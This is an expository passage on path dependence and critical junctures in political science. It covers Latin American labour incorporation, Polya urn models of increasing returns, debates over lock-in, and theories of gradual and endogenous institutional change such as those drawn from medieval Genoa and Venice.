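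Collier and Munck also distinguish the core of the legacy, which is the partisan affiliation of unions, from secondary effects such as the survival or collapse of regimes in the 1960s and 1970s. The core probably has the tighter causal connection to incorporation, and they warn against calling the regime outcomes inevitable. On this reading, Vargas's policies help explain why Brazilian unions lacked a secure place in a governing party, but they did not make the coup of 1964 certain.

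### Testing rival explanations

A constant cause could also have produced some of these patterns. Besides the strike-prone mines and oilfields, Collier and Collier consider the structure of Argentina's society and economy before and after incorporation. One plausible constant cause is that Argentina exported beef and wheat, which its urban workers also ate. A devaluation raised both landowners' incomes and workers' food bills, so the two groups had a recurring reason to fight over economic policy whatever Perón had done.

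The comparison with Peru counts against exports as a complete explanation of the stalemate, because Peru had different exports and still reached one. But it does not rule out that explanation for Argentina, since two countries can reach similar outcomes for different reasons. The form of the Argentine conflict is stronger evidence that exports are not the whole explanation. Trade in beef and wheat could explain why workers and landowners quarrelled, but not why the quarrel centred for decades on whether one particular party could stand for election.

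International events are another rival explanation, because the early Cold War put pressure on the whole region at about the same time. Brazil banned its Communist Party in 1947 and Chile banned its own in 1948, when coups also removed elected governments in Peru and Venezuela. Ruth Berins Collier later wrote a chapter weighing historical against proximate causes in the politics of that decade. A common pressure may explain why several governments turned to the right together, but it cannot by itself explain why their party systems then diverged. It also reached the countries at different steps of the template. In Peru and Venezuela it helped to end incorporation, while in Chile incorporation had ended seventeen years earlier.

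### Did earlier conditions decide the outcome?

The most serious objection is that differences from before the juncture, known as critical antecedents, shaped both the choices and the results. Part of the evidence comes from Collier and Collier themselves, who found that the form of incorporation matched, to a substantial degree, landowners' control over rural labour combined with their influence in the state.

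Landowners' control could also have affected party systems directly. Many Chilean landowners could direct their tenants' votes until an electoral reform in 1958 made the ballot effectively secret. Those votes kept conservative parties strong in Congress while the left was growing in the cities and mines. Chilean politics might therefore have polarised even if Alessandri and Ibáñez had treated unions differently.

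Rural conditions, however, explain only part of the pattern. They help to explain why Mexico and Venezuela, where peasants joined the coalition on a large scale, differed from the other six countries, but those six took three different paths. Another antecedent condition, old loyalties to two established parties, helps to explain Uruguay and Colombia. Leaders' choices seem to have mattered more in separating Brazil and Chile from Peru and Argentina.

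Argentina's military government of 1943 began by repressing unions and could have continued to control them as Vargas did. Perón, a colonel in that government, took over its labour department later that year and won over union leaders by settling disputes in their favour. Rival officers had him arrested in October 1945, but a mass demonstration by workers on 17 October secured his release, and he won the presidency four months later. On 29 October the Brazilian army removed Vargas, who had also begun to appeal to workers for support. Small changes in either country that month could plausibly have led to a different relationship between unions and parties. Still, Perón had an advantage, because urban workers made up a much larger share of the population in Argentina than in Brazil.

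Collier and Munck respond to the objection by arguing that the link between antecedents and incorporation was substantial but not deterministic, and that it helps explain why incorporation took different forms. Their response is consistent with the original study, because Collier and Collier's definition of a critical juncture did not require a free choice. Strong antecedents would refute the study's causal claim only if the same party systems would have emerged without incorporation. In the same 2017 symposium, Thad Dunning argues that researchers should investigate the sequence of events in each case rather than presume contingency or determinism.

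Some of the antecedents were themselves legacies. The borders in Mazzuca's study, for example, affected whether a country later had surplus labour, which weakens unions because employers can replace strikers more easily. Including these earlier causes makes the history more complete, but it leaves less that the leaders of the 1930s and 1940s could have decided. The eight-country labour study supports the claim that incorporation had long effects better than the claim that leaders were free to choose its form. It cannot measure how much each antecedent contributed, because it covers so few countries and several of the antecedents overlap.

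### How the legacies ended

Collier and Collier assumed that every legacy must eventually end, so their framework includes how long each one lasted. When they published in 1991, some legacies had not yet ended.

In Brazil and Chile, polarised party systems helped to bring about the coups of 1964 and 1973, and the military rulers then suppressed the parties. Brazil's government abolished all existing parties in 1965, twenty years after incorporation ended. The break in Chile was less complete, because several of the old parties returned with democracy in 1990. Argentina's stalemate rested on the belief that Peronists would win any free presidential election. Their defeat in 1983 removed that basis, although the Peronist party survived.

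The integrative systems lasted longer. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, governments in Mexico and Venezuela cut spending, sold state companies and opened their markets to imports. These policies left the ruling parties with less to offer unions. Venezuela's two main parties lost the presidency in 1993, and Hugo Chávez's victory in 1998 completed the collapse of the old system. Mexico's ruling party lost the presidency in 2000, 60 years after Cárdenas left office. In Uruguay, a candidate from outside the two traditional parties first won the presidency in 2004, 88 years after incorporation ended.

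These cases are consistent with the assumption that all legacies end, but they cannot establish it. Each legacy ended through particular events, such as a coup, a debt crisis or an election defeat, and the template does not explain why such events must always occur.

The end date also depends on which part of the legacy one follows. Brazil's party system of 1945 lasted only twenty years, but the union tax that Vargas introduced in 1940 survived the return of elections, 21 years of military rule and the democratic constitution of 1988. Unions kept receiving money from workers who had never joined them, which gave many union leaders a reason to defend the system. Congress made the payment voluntary in 2017.

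## How institutions reinforce themselves

Brazil's union tax lasted for 77 years partly because it funded the union leaders who defended it. Pierson built a general theory of this kind of self-reinforcement by adapting economists' work on increasing returns to politics. He argued that politics is especially prone to increasing returns, and that people find it harder to correct mistakes in politics than in markets.

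### The Polya urn

The theory starts from a mathematical process called a Polya urn. A very large urn contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. Each draw makes the same colour more likely on the next draw, so the process has increasing returns.

The first draw always changes the red share by about 17 percentage points, from one half to either two thirds or one third. If the first ball is red, a second red ball adds only 8 more points, while a black one returns the share to one half. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 50 of each colour, a single draw is still random but changes the share by only about half a point. From that even split, the red share has about a 95 percent chance of finishing between 40 and 60 percent, however long the drawing continues.

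At the start, by contrast, every final share is equally likely. In four draws, for example, the chance of drawing red, red, red and then black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of black, red, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. Three reds and one black can come in four orders, each with a chance of 1/20, so the chance of drawing three reds is 1/5. The same calculation gives 1/5 for zero, one, two and four reds. After 1,000 draws, each of the 1,001 possible numbers of reds is equally likely.

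Pierson concludes that sequence is crucial, because early draws strongly affect the mix of colours the urn settles on. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the order of past draws has no effect beyond the number of each colour drawn. After three reds and one black, the urn contains the same balls whatever order they were drawn in, so the chances of drawing each colour next are also the same. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path". The two claims are compatible. An early red draw makes later red draws more likely, but once those later draws have been made, the early one affects the next draw no more than they do.

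### When one option wins outright

The Polya urn shows how early chance can lead to later inertia, but one colour rarely takes over almost completely. Since every final share is equally likely, one colour finishes with more than 99 percent in only about one run in fifty. The chance of drawing red always equals the red share, so a colour that is ahead does not tend to increase its share. If two thirds of the balls are red, two thirds of the new balls will be red on average, and the expected share stays the same.

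Arthur worked with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski on non-linear urns, in which the chance of adding a red ball can differ from the share of balls that are red. Suppose each colour's chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls. A colour with 60 percent of the balls then has a 69 percent chance of gaining the next one, and a colour with 75 percent has a 90 percent chance. Any lead tends to grow, and one colour's share eventually approaches 100 percent. Pierson suggests that a process with only two possible end states probably models many path-dependent social processes better than the Polya urn does.

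The two urns also differ in how long an unbroken run can last. Suppose the first ball is red. In the Polya urn, the chance that a black ball ends the run is 1 in 3 on the second draw, 1 in 4 on the third and 1 in 5 on the fourth. The chance keeps falling, but so slowly that a black ball will almost certainly appear eventually. In the squared urn, the chances are 1 in 5, 1 in 10 and 1 in 17, and they fall so quickly that in about 54 percent of cases no black ball ever appears. Both urns have increasing returns, but they are strong enough for a run to last forever only in the squared urn.

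Urn models suit many small choices better than one large decision. Ebbinghaus (2005) distinguishes the "trodden path", which forms as people repeat others' spontaneous choices, from "branching pathways", where actors at a juncture must choose among the available options. He finds the trodden path too deterministic to explain institutional change. A constitution does not emerge from thousands of random draws, but an urn model may still describe how officials, firms and voters adjust to it one by one after its adoption.

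### Where increasing returns come from

Arthur gave such processes four properties:

- **Unpredictability.** Early events are partly random and have large effects, so several end states are possible.
- **Inflexibility.** The further the process has gone, the harder it is to change course. A subsidy to a rival technology therefore achieves more early than late.
- **Nonergodicity.** Early accidents do not cancel out over time.
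- **Potential inefficiency.** The option that wins may pay less in the long run than one that lost.

W. Brian Arthur's working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* shows unpredictability, inflexibility and nonergodicity in a simple model of people choosing between rival technologies.

Arthur also identified four sources of increasing returns. When set-up costs are large, people have reason to keep using what they have already built. Through learning, people get better at using a product the longer they use it. Coordination effects make an option more valuable to each user as others adopt it. With adaptive expectations, people choose what they expect others to choose, which helps make the expectation come true.

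The economic historian Douglass North argued that all four apply to institutions. For example, drafting a country's commercial code and training judges in it is expensive, and lawyers become more skilled the longer they work with it. A firm benefits from using the same kinds of contract as its suppliers. Law students study the code because they expect it to remain in force, and their training gives them a reason to want it kept.

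Paul David, another economic historian, argues in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?* (1994) that past experience gives people consistent expectations of each other, which lets them coordinate without central direction. He also compares an organisation's information channels and codes to durable equipment. A ministry's filing system and reporting lines, for example, take years to establish, and its staff would have to learn any replacement.

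Railways show how such an arrangement can outlast all its parts. According to an article on the economic history site EH.net, also called *Path Dependence*, none of the early nineteenth-century equipment built for George Stephenson's track gauge is still in use, yet the gauge remains standard. Track and rolling stock wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. Something similar may help explain how a party can outlive its members. They leave a few at a time, and newcomers have to work with those who remain.

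Institutions also reinforce each other. North described an "institutional matrix", in which one institution encourages organisations that suit it, which then support further institutions. He used this to explain why poor countries do not just adopt the practices of rich ones. If a country's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates, and they will have little use for institutions that reward trade.

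### Increasing returns and real alternatives

Page argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, so we cannot infer from them that history could have gone another way. He tests for path dependence by asking whether the long-run outcome depends on what happened earlier.

To show that increasing returns are not sufficient for path dependence, Page starts with an urn containing one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour. Drawing brown adds only brown balls, two in the first round, four in the second, six in the third and so on. Both colours have increasing returns, because drawing either makes it more likely to be drawn next time. But the returns to brown are so much stronger that its share approaches 100 percent in every run.

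Page thinks the early car market worked this way. Electric cars initially outsold petrol cars. Each type of car, whether steam, electric or petrol, became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought it. But most Americans lived in the countryside, where petrol was much easier to supply than electricity. Page suggests that if history were rerun a million times, the petrol engine would probably win almost every time.

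Page also shows that history can matter without increasing returns. One of his urns starts with one maroon ball and one brown one. No balls are added, so the two colours remain equally likely until one comes up three times in a row, and then the other colour is removed. In another urn, drawing a red ball adds a maroon one and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one, while green and brown are paired in the same way. Drawing a colour makes it less likely next time, but the balance between the two pairs behaves exactly like a Polya urn and can settle at any ratio.

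These cases affect Pierson's theory in different ways. The urn with two pairs fits North's matrix, because the pair reinforces itself even though neither colour does. A researcher who studied each institution separately would miss this. Removing the losing colour is more like banning a rival party, an important way to win in politics that need not involve increasing returns. The petrol car is a bigger problem for claims about critical junctures. Self-reinforcement can explain why an institution is hard to remove, but it does not show that a different institution could have taken its place. Showing that requires evidence about the juncture itself, such as the options actors considered and rejected.

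### Whether inferior outcomes persist

Arthur's claim that the winning option may be the worse one has caused the most argument. In one of his examples, the first person to adopt technology A receives a payoff of 10, while the first to adopt technology B would receive 4. Each technology's payoff rises as more people adopt it, but B's rises faster and is higher than A's would be once more than thirty people have adopted it. If each person considers only the immediate payoff, the first chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards.

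Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), object that this example leaves out foresight and ownership. If adopters know the payoffs and expect a large market, they will choose B. If most of them do not know, someone who does could buy the rights to B, subsidise the early adopters and recover the money from later ones. A bad outcome persists only if somebody recognises the better option and yet nobody manages to profit from that knowledge, which Liebowitz and Margolis think is rare.

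Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when someone happens to part their hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can and discover later that an alternative would have been better. Third-degree path dependence involves an avoidable error. It is less common than the other two, and they argue that it is the only kind that conflicts with standard economics.

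Their main case is the contest between the videotape formats Betamax and VHS. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS arrived in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time, and within months it was outselling Betamax. The formats used very similar technology, but VHS had a larger cassette and kept its advantage in playing time. On this account, Betamax lost despite its early lead because consumers chose the format that suited them better.

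Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985, David argued that the layout survived because of when people adopted it, not because it was efficient. He repeated a claim that typists could recover the cost of retraining on the rival Dvorak layout within ten days, which would make staying with QWERTY an avoidable mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis challenged the historical evidence for this in 1990, and Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior options in private markets had no empirical support. They added that less was known about settings outside markets.

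Pierson concentrates on those settings in his reply. Nobody can patent a constitution, or raise venture capital to build a better court system and keep the gains. The markets that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on also depend on property rights and other institutions, whose development needs explaining. Knowing about unavoidable mistakes may be of little use to a policymaker, but it still helps explain why societies developed as they did.

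This dispute is mostly about efficiency, and an institution can be both efficient and very hard to change. Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about every product they discuss, increasing returns could still make arrangements last. Their argument suggests, though, that bad arrangements should have a higher hazard rate where someone can profit from replacing them. In politics, people may not agree on which arrangements are bad. If an electoral law keeps one party in office for decades, the party's opponents see the law as inferior, but the party has no wish to change it.

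### Why politics is prone to increasing returns

Pierson gives four reasons to expect increasing returns in politics, and the American party system illustrates all of them. Since the 1850s, a Democrat or a Republican has won every presidential election, despite a civil war, mass immigration and industrialisation.

Much political action is collective, so its results depend on what other people do. A voter who dislikes both main parties gains little by supporting a third unless many others do the same, whereas a shopper who dislikes a product can buy another one. Candidates who finish second or third often win nothing. In 1992 Ross Perot, a businessman running as an independent, won almost 19 percent of the presidential vote but no votes in the electoral college. Voters and donors who expect this have a reason to stay with the main parties, and a new party must put a lot of money and effort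 into organising before it can change their expectations.

Pierson cites research by the political scientist Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations as evidence that organisations persist once they have overcome these costs. Skocpol identified 58 associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least fifty years, and the other 21 did not. This shows considerable persistence among successful organisations, but the sample excludes those that never became large.

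Politics also involves many institutions, whose rules bind even people who dislike them. As individuals and organisations invest in skills and relationships that suit the existing rules, they would lose more by abandoning them. American candidates run in districts that elect only one member, and many spend years building support within one of the two parties. Public funding also rewarded past success. Under a 1974 law, a party that had won at least 25 percent of the previous presidential vote could receive a full grant for its campaign. A new party could receive money only after the election, and only if it had won at least 5 percent of the vote.

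Those who hold authority can use it to gain more. Pierson treats this as separate from the sources of self-reinforcement that Arthur and North described, because the winners can impose rules on the losers. In 1968, for example, Ohio required a new party to collect signatures equal to 15 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor to get on the ballot. The Democrats and Republicans, who had made the law, could stay on it by winning 10 percent of the vote. The Supreme Court struck down Ohio's rules that year, so this advantage had limits.

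A small difference in power can grow in this way until open conflict disappears. Pierson draws on John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian valley, *Power and Powerlessness* (1980). At first, one group has to impose its wishes openly on another. Later, the weaker group anticipates defeat and stops making demands, and it may eventually accept the stronger group's view of what is possible. An observer who arrives at this stage may wrongly conclude that everybody wants the institution because nobody challenges it.

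Finally, politics is opaque. Unlike shoppers, who can compare prices, voters can rarely tell which policy caused which result, so they often have to judge by their existing beliefs. People tend to accept information that fits those beliefs and discard information that doesn't. The political scientist Larry Bartels found that in a 1988 survey, more than half of strong Democrats said inflation had worsened under Ronald Reagan, a Republican president, when it had fallen from about 13 percent to 4 percent. Voters who judge this way are unlikely to leave their party when its opponents succeed.

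A constant cause explains part of the persistence of the two main American parties. Throughout, the United States has held elections in which only the leading candidate wins, which discourages third parties. But this explains why there are two large parties better than it explains why they have stayed the same two. Britain also elects one member per district, yet Labour replaced the Liberals as one of its two main parties in the 1920s. Self-reinforcement also preserved the American parties much better than their coalitions. White southerners, once the most reliable Democrats, later became strongly Republican.

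### Why correction is weak

Economists expect competition and learning to remove bad arrangements from markets, but Pierson argues that both are much weaker in politics. Unlike a firm, a badly run ministry usually has no rival to lose customers to. Politicians and voters do learn, but politics is opaque enough that they struggle to identify what went wrong, and those who do must still persuade others to support the change.

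The people who could change an institution often have little reason to, because the drawbacks of switching usually come quickly and the benefits arrive later, perhaps under another government. Pierson quotes David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 dismissed the long-term problems of Social Security, the public pension system. He did not want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010".

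Political institutions are also designed to be difficult to change. A party that expects to lose power may write rules that its successors cannot easily reverse, even if the rules restrict the party itself. Rulers may also bind themselves because they benefit from being trusted. A monarch who gives parliament control over taxation can reassure people that he will not seize their wealth, and the economy may grow faster as a result. Both motives lead to high barriers, such as the large majorities needed to amend the American constitution.

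Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to change at once. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units, which he considers a modest case because switching cost fairly little and the main problem was getting everyone to do it at the same time. Where switching is expensive, he doubts that governments will usually be willing or able to act. Still, governments can use their authority to break a path as well as entrench it, depending on who holds power.

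### Four mechanisms of reproduction

Pierson explains why political institutions tend to reinforce themselves, but different institutions may do so for different reasons. Mahoney's *Path dependence in historical sociology* (2000) distinguishes four mechanisms of reproduction and links each to a different kind of reversal.

| Mechanism | Why the institution continues | What can reverse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
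| Utility | People judge that keeping it costs them less than changing it | Competition or learning alters their calculation |
| Function | It serves a larger system | An outside shock changes what the system needs |
| Power | An elite benefits from it and protects it | The elite weakens, or the groups below it grow stronger |
| Legitimacy | People believe it is right or appropriate | Their values or beliefs change |

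Each mechanism can reinforce itself. An institution that gives a group more power enables the group to extend the institution, which further increases the group's power. In the legitimacy mechanism, an early decision becomes a precedent, and later decisions that follow it make it seem more natural. Thelen (2013) notes that Mahoney's approach goes back to Stinchcombe.

Some of the Latin American cases fit this scheme. Mexican union leaders stayed in the ruling party for its benefits, which is an example of utility, and spending cuts reduced those benefits. Chilean landowners controlled their tenants' votes, which is an example of power, and the secret ballot weakened that control. Each remedy would have achieved much less in the other case, because a secret ballot would not have made the Mexican party's benefits less attractive to union leaders, and spending cuts would not have stopped Chilean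 landowners from watching how their tenants voted.

An institution may also rest on several mechanisms at once. A monarchy might survive because people think it legitimate, because courtiers profit from it and because replacing it would be expensive. If people stopped thinking it legitimate, the courtiers could still defend it. But the mechanisms often depend on each other, since courtiers may find it hard to defend a king whom nobody respects. Additional mechanisms therefore often protect an institution less than they would if they failed independently.

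Only some of the processes that sustain an institution make it path dependent in the narrow sense. Thomas Rixen and Lora Viola, in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, would reserve the term for processes that are both self-reinforcing and endogenous, meaning that they arise from within the institution. A constitution's legitimacy meets this standard if schools teach children to revere the constitution and the constitution protects those schools. If people support the constitution because of a religion that would flourish without it, their support is a constant cause. An institution's function may also fail to meet the standard, because a system may need the institution every year without that need ever growing.

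### Whether self-reinforcement makes an outcome permanent

Some of Pierson's language suggests permanence. In the abstract of his article, he claims that courses of action "can be almost impossible to reverse", and he acknowledges that Arthur's urns settle down and then essentially stop. But when he considers the objection that this makes society look too static, he calls the idea of a "permanently frozen" social landscape hardly credible and denies that path dependence implies it.

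Pierson claims that change continues within limits until something "erodes or swamps" the mechanisms of reproduction. A long period of self-reinforcement can remove options that were once available and influence the form of later changes, but it does not prevent all later change. Pierson expects major turning points when new conditions disrupt the particular mechanisms that kept the old path going, so he wants researchers to identify those mechanisms. He pays less attention to change that builds up gradually or that the institution itself causes.

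Page uses the Ergodic Theorem to show what a claim of permanent influence requires. Suppose that a society has a finite number of possible states, that the chances of moving between them never change, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. The theorem implies that the share of time the society spends in each state over the long run does not depend on where it began. For the starting point to matter forever, at least one of these conditions has to fail.

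In a simple model, a country is always either a monarchy or a republic. Each year a monarchy has a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a republic, and a republic has a 0.2 percent chance of becoming a monarchy. Over the long run, the country will be a monarchy two thirds of the time, whichever it was at first. The influence of the starting point halves about every 231 years. After 1,000 years, a country that began as a monarchy is only 5 percentage points more likely to be a monarchy than one that began as a republic.

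Self-reinforcement does not necessarily change this conclusion. Suppose each regime becomes more secure with age, but its yearly hazard never falls below 0.01 percent. The starting point would matter for much longer, but its influence would still fade. Its influence would last forever only if the hazard kept falling fast enough, as in the squared urn, or if leaving the regime became impossible.

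## How entrenched institutions change

In the model above, a country is a monarchy one year and a republic the next. Many real institutions change gradually, and no single year marks the end of the old institution. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to abolish the House of Lords, a chamber of mostly hereditary aristocrats, but never did so despite several chances. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), trace how the chamber changed instead. A Liberal government reduced its powers in 1911, a Conservative government added members appointed for life in 1958, and a Labour government removed most of the hereditary peers in 1999. By 2006 the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties.

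### The case for gradual transformation

The usual model of critical junctures followed by stability does not easily explain this history. It attributes major change to outside shocks, because a self-reinforcing institution gives the people inside it little reason to change it. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued instead in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a study of advanced capitalist economies, that change often comes gradually and from within, and that many small steps can transform an institution.

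Capoccia (2016) explains in *When Do Institutions “Bite”?* that the argument for gradual institutional change rests on the gap between a rule's wording and its application. Legislators cannot foresee every case or supervise every official, rules conflict, and circumstances change. People who must follow a rule can use these openings to bend it towards their own interests. Thousands of these departures over several decades can change what the institution does, even though each one makes little difference.

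Mahoney and Thelen add that most institutions distribute money, rights or power unequally, so somebody usually has a reason to change them. Those who benefit must keep finding allies and winning disputes about what the rules mean. Mahoney and Thelen conclude that there is "nothing automatic, self-perpetuating, or self-reinforcing" about institutions. They cite Dan Slater's study of Suharto, who ruled Indonesia for about three decades until 1998. Suharto lasted because he kept building new coalitions and balancing his supporters against each other. But this balancing also helped to bring down his regime, because it weakened the army and other organisations that might have used force to save it.

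This conflicts with Pierson's theory, in which power tends to bring more power. The two views probably suit different institutions. Nobody has to organise a coalition to keep a railway gauge standard, because any company that changed its gauge alone would be worse off. A dictator whose subordinates want his job has to work much harder to stay in power.

### Displacement, layering, drift and conversion

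Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change, which they take from Streeck and Thelen. In displacement, new rules replace the old ones, either suddenly or as people gradually move to a rival institution. In layering, reformers leave the old rules in place but add new ones that change how the old ones work. In drift, the rules stay the same, but changed circumstances give them different effects. In conversion, people keep the wording of the rules but use them for a new purpose.

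The likely mode of change depends on whether the institution's defenders can veto changes and on how much discretion people have in interpreting and enforcing its rules.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong vetoes make displacement difficult and help defenders stop open attempts to reinterpret the rules. Defenders find it harder to block an addition that leaves the original rules untouched. Vetoes are also little use against drift, because preventing drift requires new action. Discretion matters because drift and conversion both depend on a gap between the rules and what people do. Without that gap, reformers have to write new rules, either beside the old ones or in place of them.

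China's move towards markets after 1978 is an example of gradual displacement. Private and local firms competed with the state-controlled economy, and more and more people moved to them. State firms produced more than three quarters of China's industrial output in 1978 but about a third by the mid-1990s.

Brazil's health system changed through layering. The political scientist Tulia Falleti found that reformers who wanted universal health care entered the system during the military dictatorship of 1964–1985. They could not oppose the regime openly, but its efforts to extend its reach into the countryside gave them openings. They built municipal services within and alongside the existing system. They already had a working model when the constitution of 1988 made health care a universal right.

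Japan's system for electing parliament drifted. People moved to the cities after the Second World War, but the governing Liberal Democratic Party, which was strongest in the countryside, avoided moving enough seats to match. By the 1972 election, a vote in the most favoured district counted for almost five times as much as one in the least favoured.

France's Auroux laws of the early 1980s are a case of conversion. A Socialist government wanted to strengthen the country's weak trade unions by giving workers more say in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to promote firm-level representation that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining weakened. The political scientist Chris Howell traced the ambiguities to a compromise on the left, where a minority preferred workers' self-management.

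Some of these cases do not fit the scheme well. Displacement happened in China because Communist Party leaders, who could have vetoed markets, chose to allow them. Japanese officials had little discretion over how many seats each district received, yet the system drifted. The scheme is more useful for asking why reformers chose a particular strategy than for predicting what will happen to an institution.

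Discretion can also make an institution stronger. In 1964, Congress created a commission to enforce equal opportunity in employment but gave it very limited powers. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges interpreted the law broadly. This produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Opponents of an institution may also come to defend it. German unions opposed training by firms in the late nineteenth century, but as more of their members gained qualifications that way, the unions tried to control the system instead of ending it.

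Gradual change makes it harder to say how long an institution has lasted. Estimating a hazard rate requires being able to tell when an institution has ended. Capoccia points out that whether a change counts as a transformation depends on what one considers the institution's basic political logic. The House of Lords has lasted for centuries if its essential feature is being a second chamber, but it largely ended in 1999 if that feature is the hereditary right of aristocrats to make law. Anyone who claims that an institution could last forever therefore has to say which of its features would last.

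### Institutions that undermine themselves

Economists often call an institution self-enforcing when each person's best choice is to comply as long as others do. In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) explain how such an institution can change without an outside cause, which seems impossible if everyone's best choice is to comply. They examine how the institution affects the conditions that make compliance worthwhile, which they call quasi-parameters. For example, people deciding whether to obey a city's rules this year can treat the city's wealth as fixed, but over fifty years the rules may change it a great deal.

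An institution is self-reinforcing if these slow changes widen the range of circumstances in which people will comply with it, and self-undermining if they narrow that range. Greif and Laitin illustrate the difference with medieval Genoa and Venice, two trading cities with similar opportunities and forms of government.

Elected consuls who represented the main clans governed Genoa from 1096 to 1194. The two strongest clans cooperated in trade and conquest, and each refrained from seizing the city because it feared the other's forces. But cooperation made Genoa richer, which gave each clan more reason to seize it.

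A calculation with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose that two clans share a city's income equally. A clan that attacks the other has a 60 percent chance of taking all the income, and fighting costs it 10. If a foreign enemy threatens the city, there is also a 20 percent chance that the enemy conquers the city during the fighting and leaves the attacker with nothing.

| Situation | City's income | Expected payoff from peace | Expected payoff from attacking |
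| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor city, no foreign threat | 80 | 40 | 38 |
| Rich city, foreign threat | 150 | 75 | 62 |
| Rich city, no foreign threat | 150 | 75 | 80 |

Genoa went through all three situations. From 1154, the emperor Frederick Barbarossa tried to regain control of northern Italy, and the threat helped keep the clans at peace while the city grew rich. In 1164, civil wars in Germany drew the emperor away. The foreign threat was as low as it had been before 1154, but control of the city was worth more, and Genoa fell into a long civil war.

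In 1194 a later emperor, who needed Genoa's navy, pressed the clans to accept a new arrangement. Each year the city hired an outsider, the podestà, who brought his own soldiers and judges. Genoa paid him at the end of his term. A clan that seized power would have had no reason to pay him, so he had a reason to help whichever clan was under attack. In the example, if his help cut an attacker's chance of winning from 60 to 40 percent, the payoff from attacking would fall from 80 to 50.

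The podestà kept the peace for a time, but the clans still had reasons to prepare for war. They fortified their houses, built networks of clients and taught their members to avenge insults. Commoners also gained wealth from trade and formed a faction of their own. Eventually the podestà could no longer keep the balance, and the system collapsed.

Venice had also suffered from clan wars, fought over the office of doge, the city's elected ruler. From 1032 the Venetians limited the doge's power, and from 1172 he was not supposed to act against his councillors' advice. They chose each doge through a long series of lotteries and nominations that no clan could easily control. Each of the main clans received a share of the profits of government regardless of its strength, and expected the others to unite against any clan that tried to take over. A clan therefore gained little by arming itself, and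 clans gradually became less important.

Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, give a less flattering account of Venice. They credit the early limits on the doge's power to a broad group of merchants who had grown rich from trade, but find that from 1297 a small group of very wealthy merchants blocked political competition. This is compatible with Greif and Laitin's claim that the republic reinforced itself. The republic lasted until Napoleon conquered it in 1797, but a smaller group held power for its last five centuries.

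Greif and Laitin's theory also explains why slow change can look sudden. People rarely notice small shifts in wealth or loyalty, and they don't reconsider a rule each time they follow it. Even someone who sees that an institution is weakening will usually comply until others seem ready to stop. Behaviour may therefore stay the same until a crisis shows people that they no longer benefit from complying. A historian who looked only at behaviour would see a long period of stability followed by a short critical juncture, although the institution had been weakening throughout.

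Mahoney and Thelen object that researchers cannot use the theory to predict which conditions an institution will alter. Greif and Laitin say that researchers have to learn this from observation, but they do make forecasts by comparing Nigeria and Estonia. Nigerian ethnic groups could obtain federal oil revenue by winning their own state, and the number of states rose from 12 to 36 by 1996. Greif and Laitin expected ethnic politics there to keep reinforcing itself. In Estonia, they expected the division between Estonians and Russian speakers to weaken because younger Russian speakers had reasons to assimilate.

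Modern policies can undermine themselves too. Jacobs and Weaver (2010), in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change*, argue that such negative feedback is probably very common, although researchers have concentrated on policies that build their own support. In later work they described three ways it happens in democracies. A policy may impose unexpected losses on groups organised enough to fight back. Voters dislike losses, so politicians who want to replace a policy can win support by drawing attention to the losses it causes. New alternatives may also make the policy easier to replace.

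American social policy provides examples. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, and charged better-off recipients an extra tax. They protested so strongly that Congress repealed most of the law the next year. Many states tested new welfare rules under federal waivers, and these rules gave Congress models when it replaced the national welfare programme in 1996.

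Jacobs and Weaver also question the assumption that positive feedback brings stability and negative feedback brings change. State pensions show why it can fail. Greif and Laitin note that pensions help people live longer and reduce their need to have children to support them in old age. Older voters then become a larger share of the electorate, so political support for pensions grows even as each worker has more pensioners to fund. Rising support may therefore commit a government to a programme it will eventually have to cut.

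Politicians cannot assume that a new policy will create its own defenders. Galvin and Thurston warn in *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* that self-reinforcement is only one of several possible outcomes. Some policies never take hold, and others unravel later.

### Junctures that settle nothing

Whole regimes can also fail to take hold. *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (Bernhard 2015) studies junctures that lead to a rapid succession of regimes instead of a lasting order. Its case is Germany, which went through the Weimar Republic, the Nazi dictatorship and Allied occupation between the fall of the Empire in 1918 and the founding of the Federal Republic in 1949.

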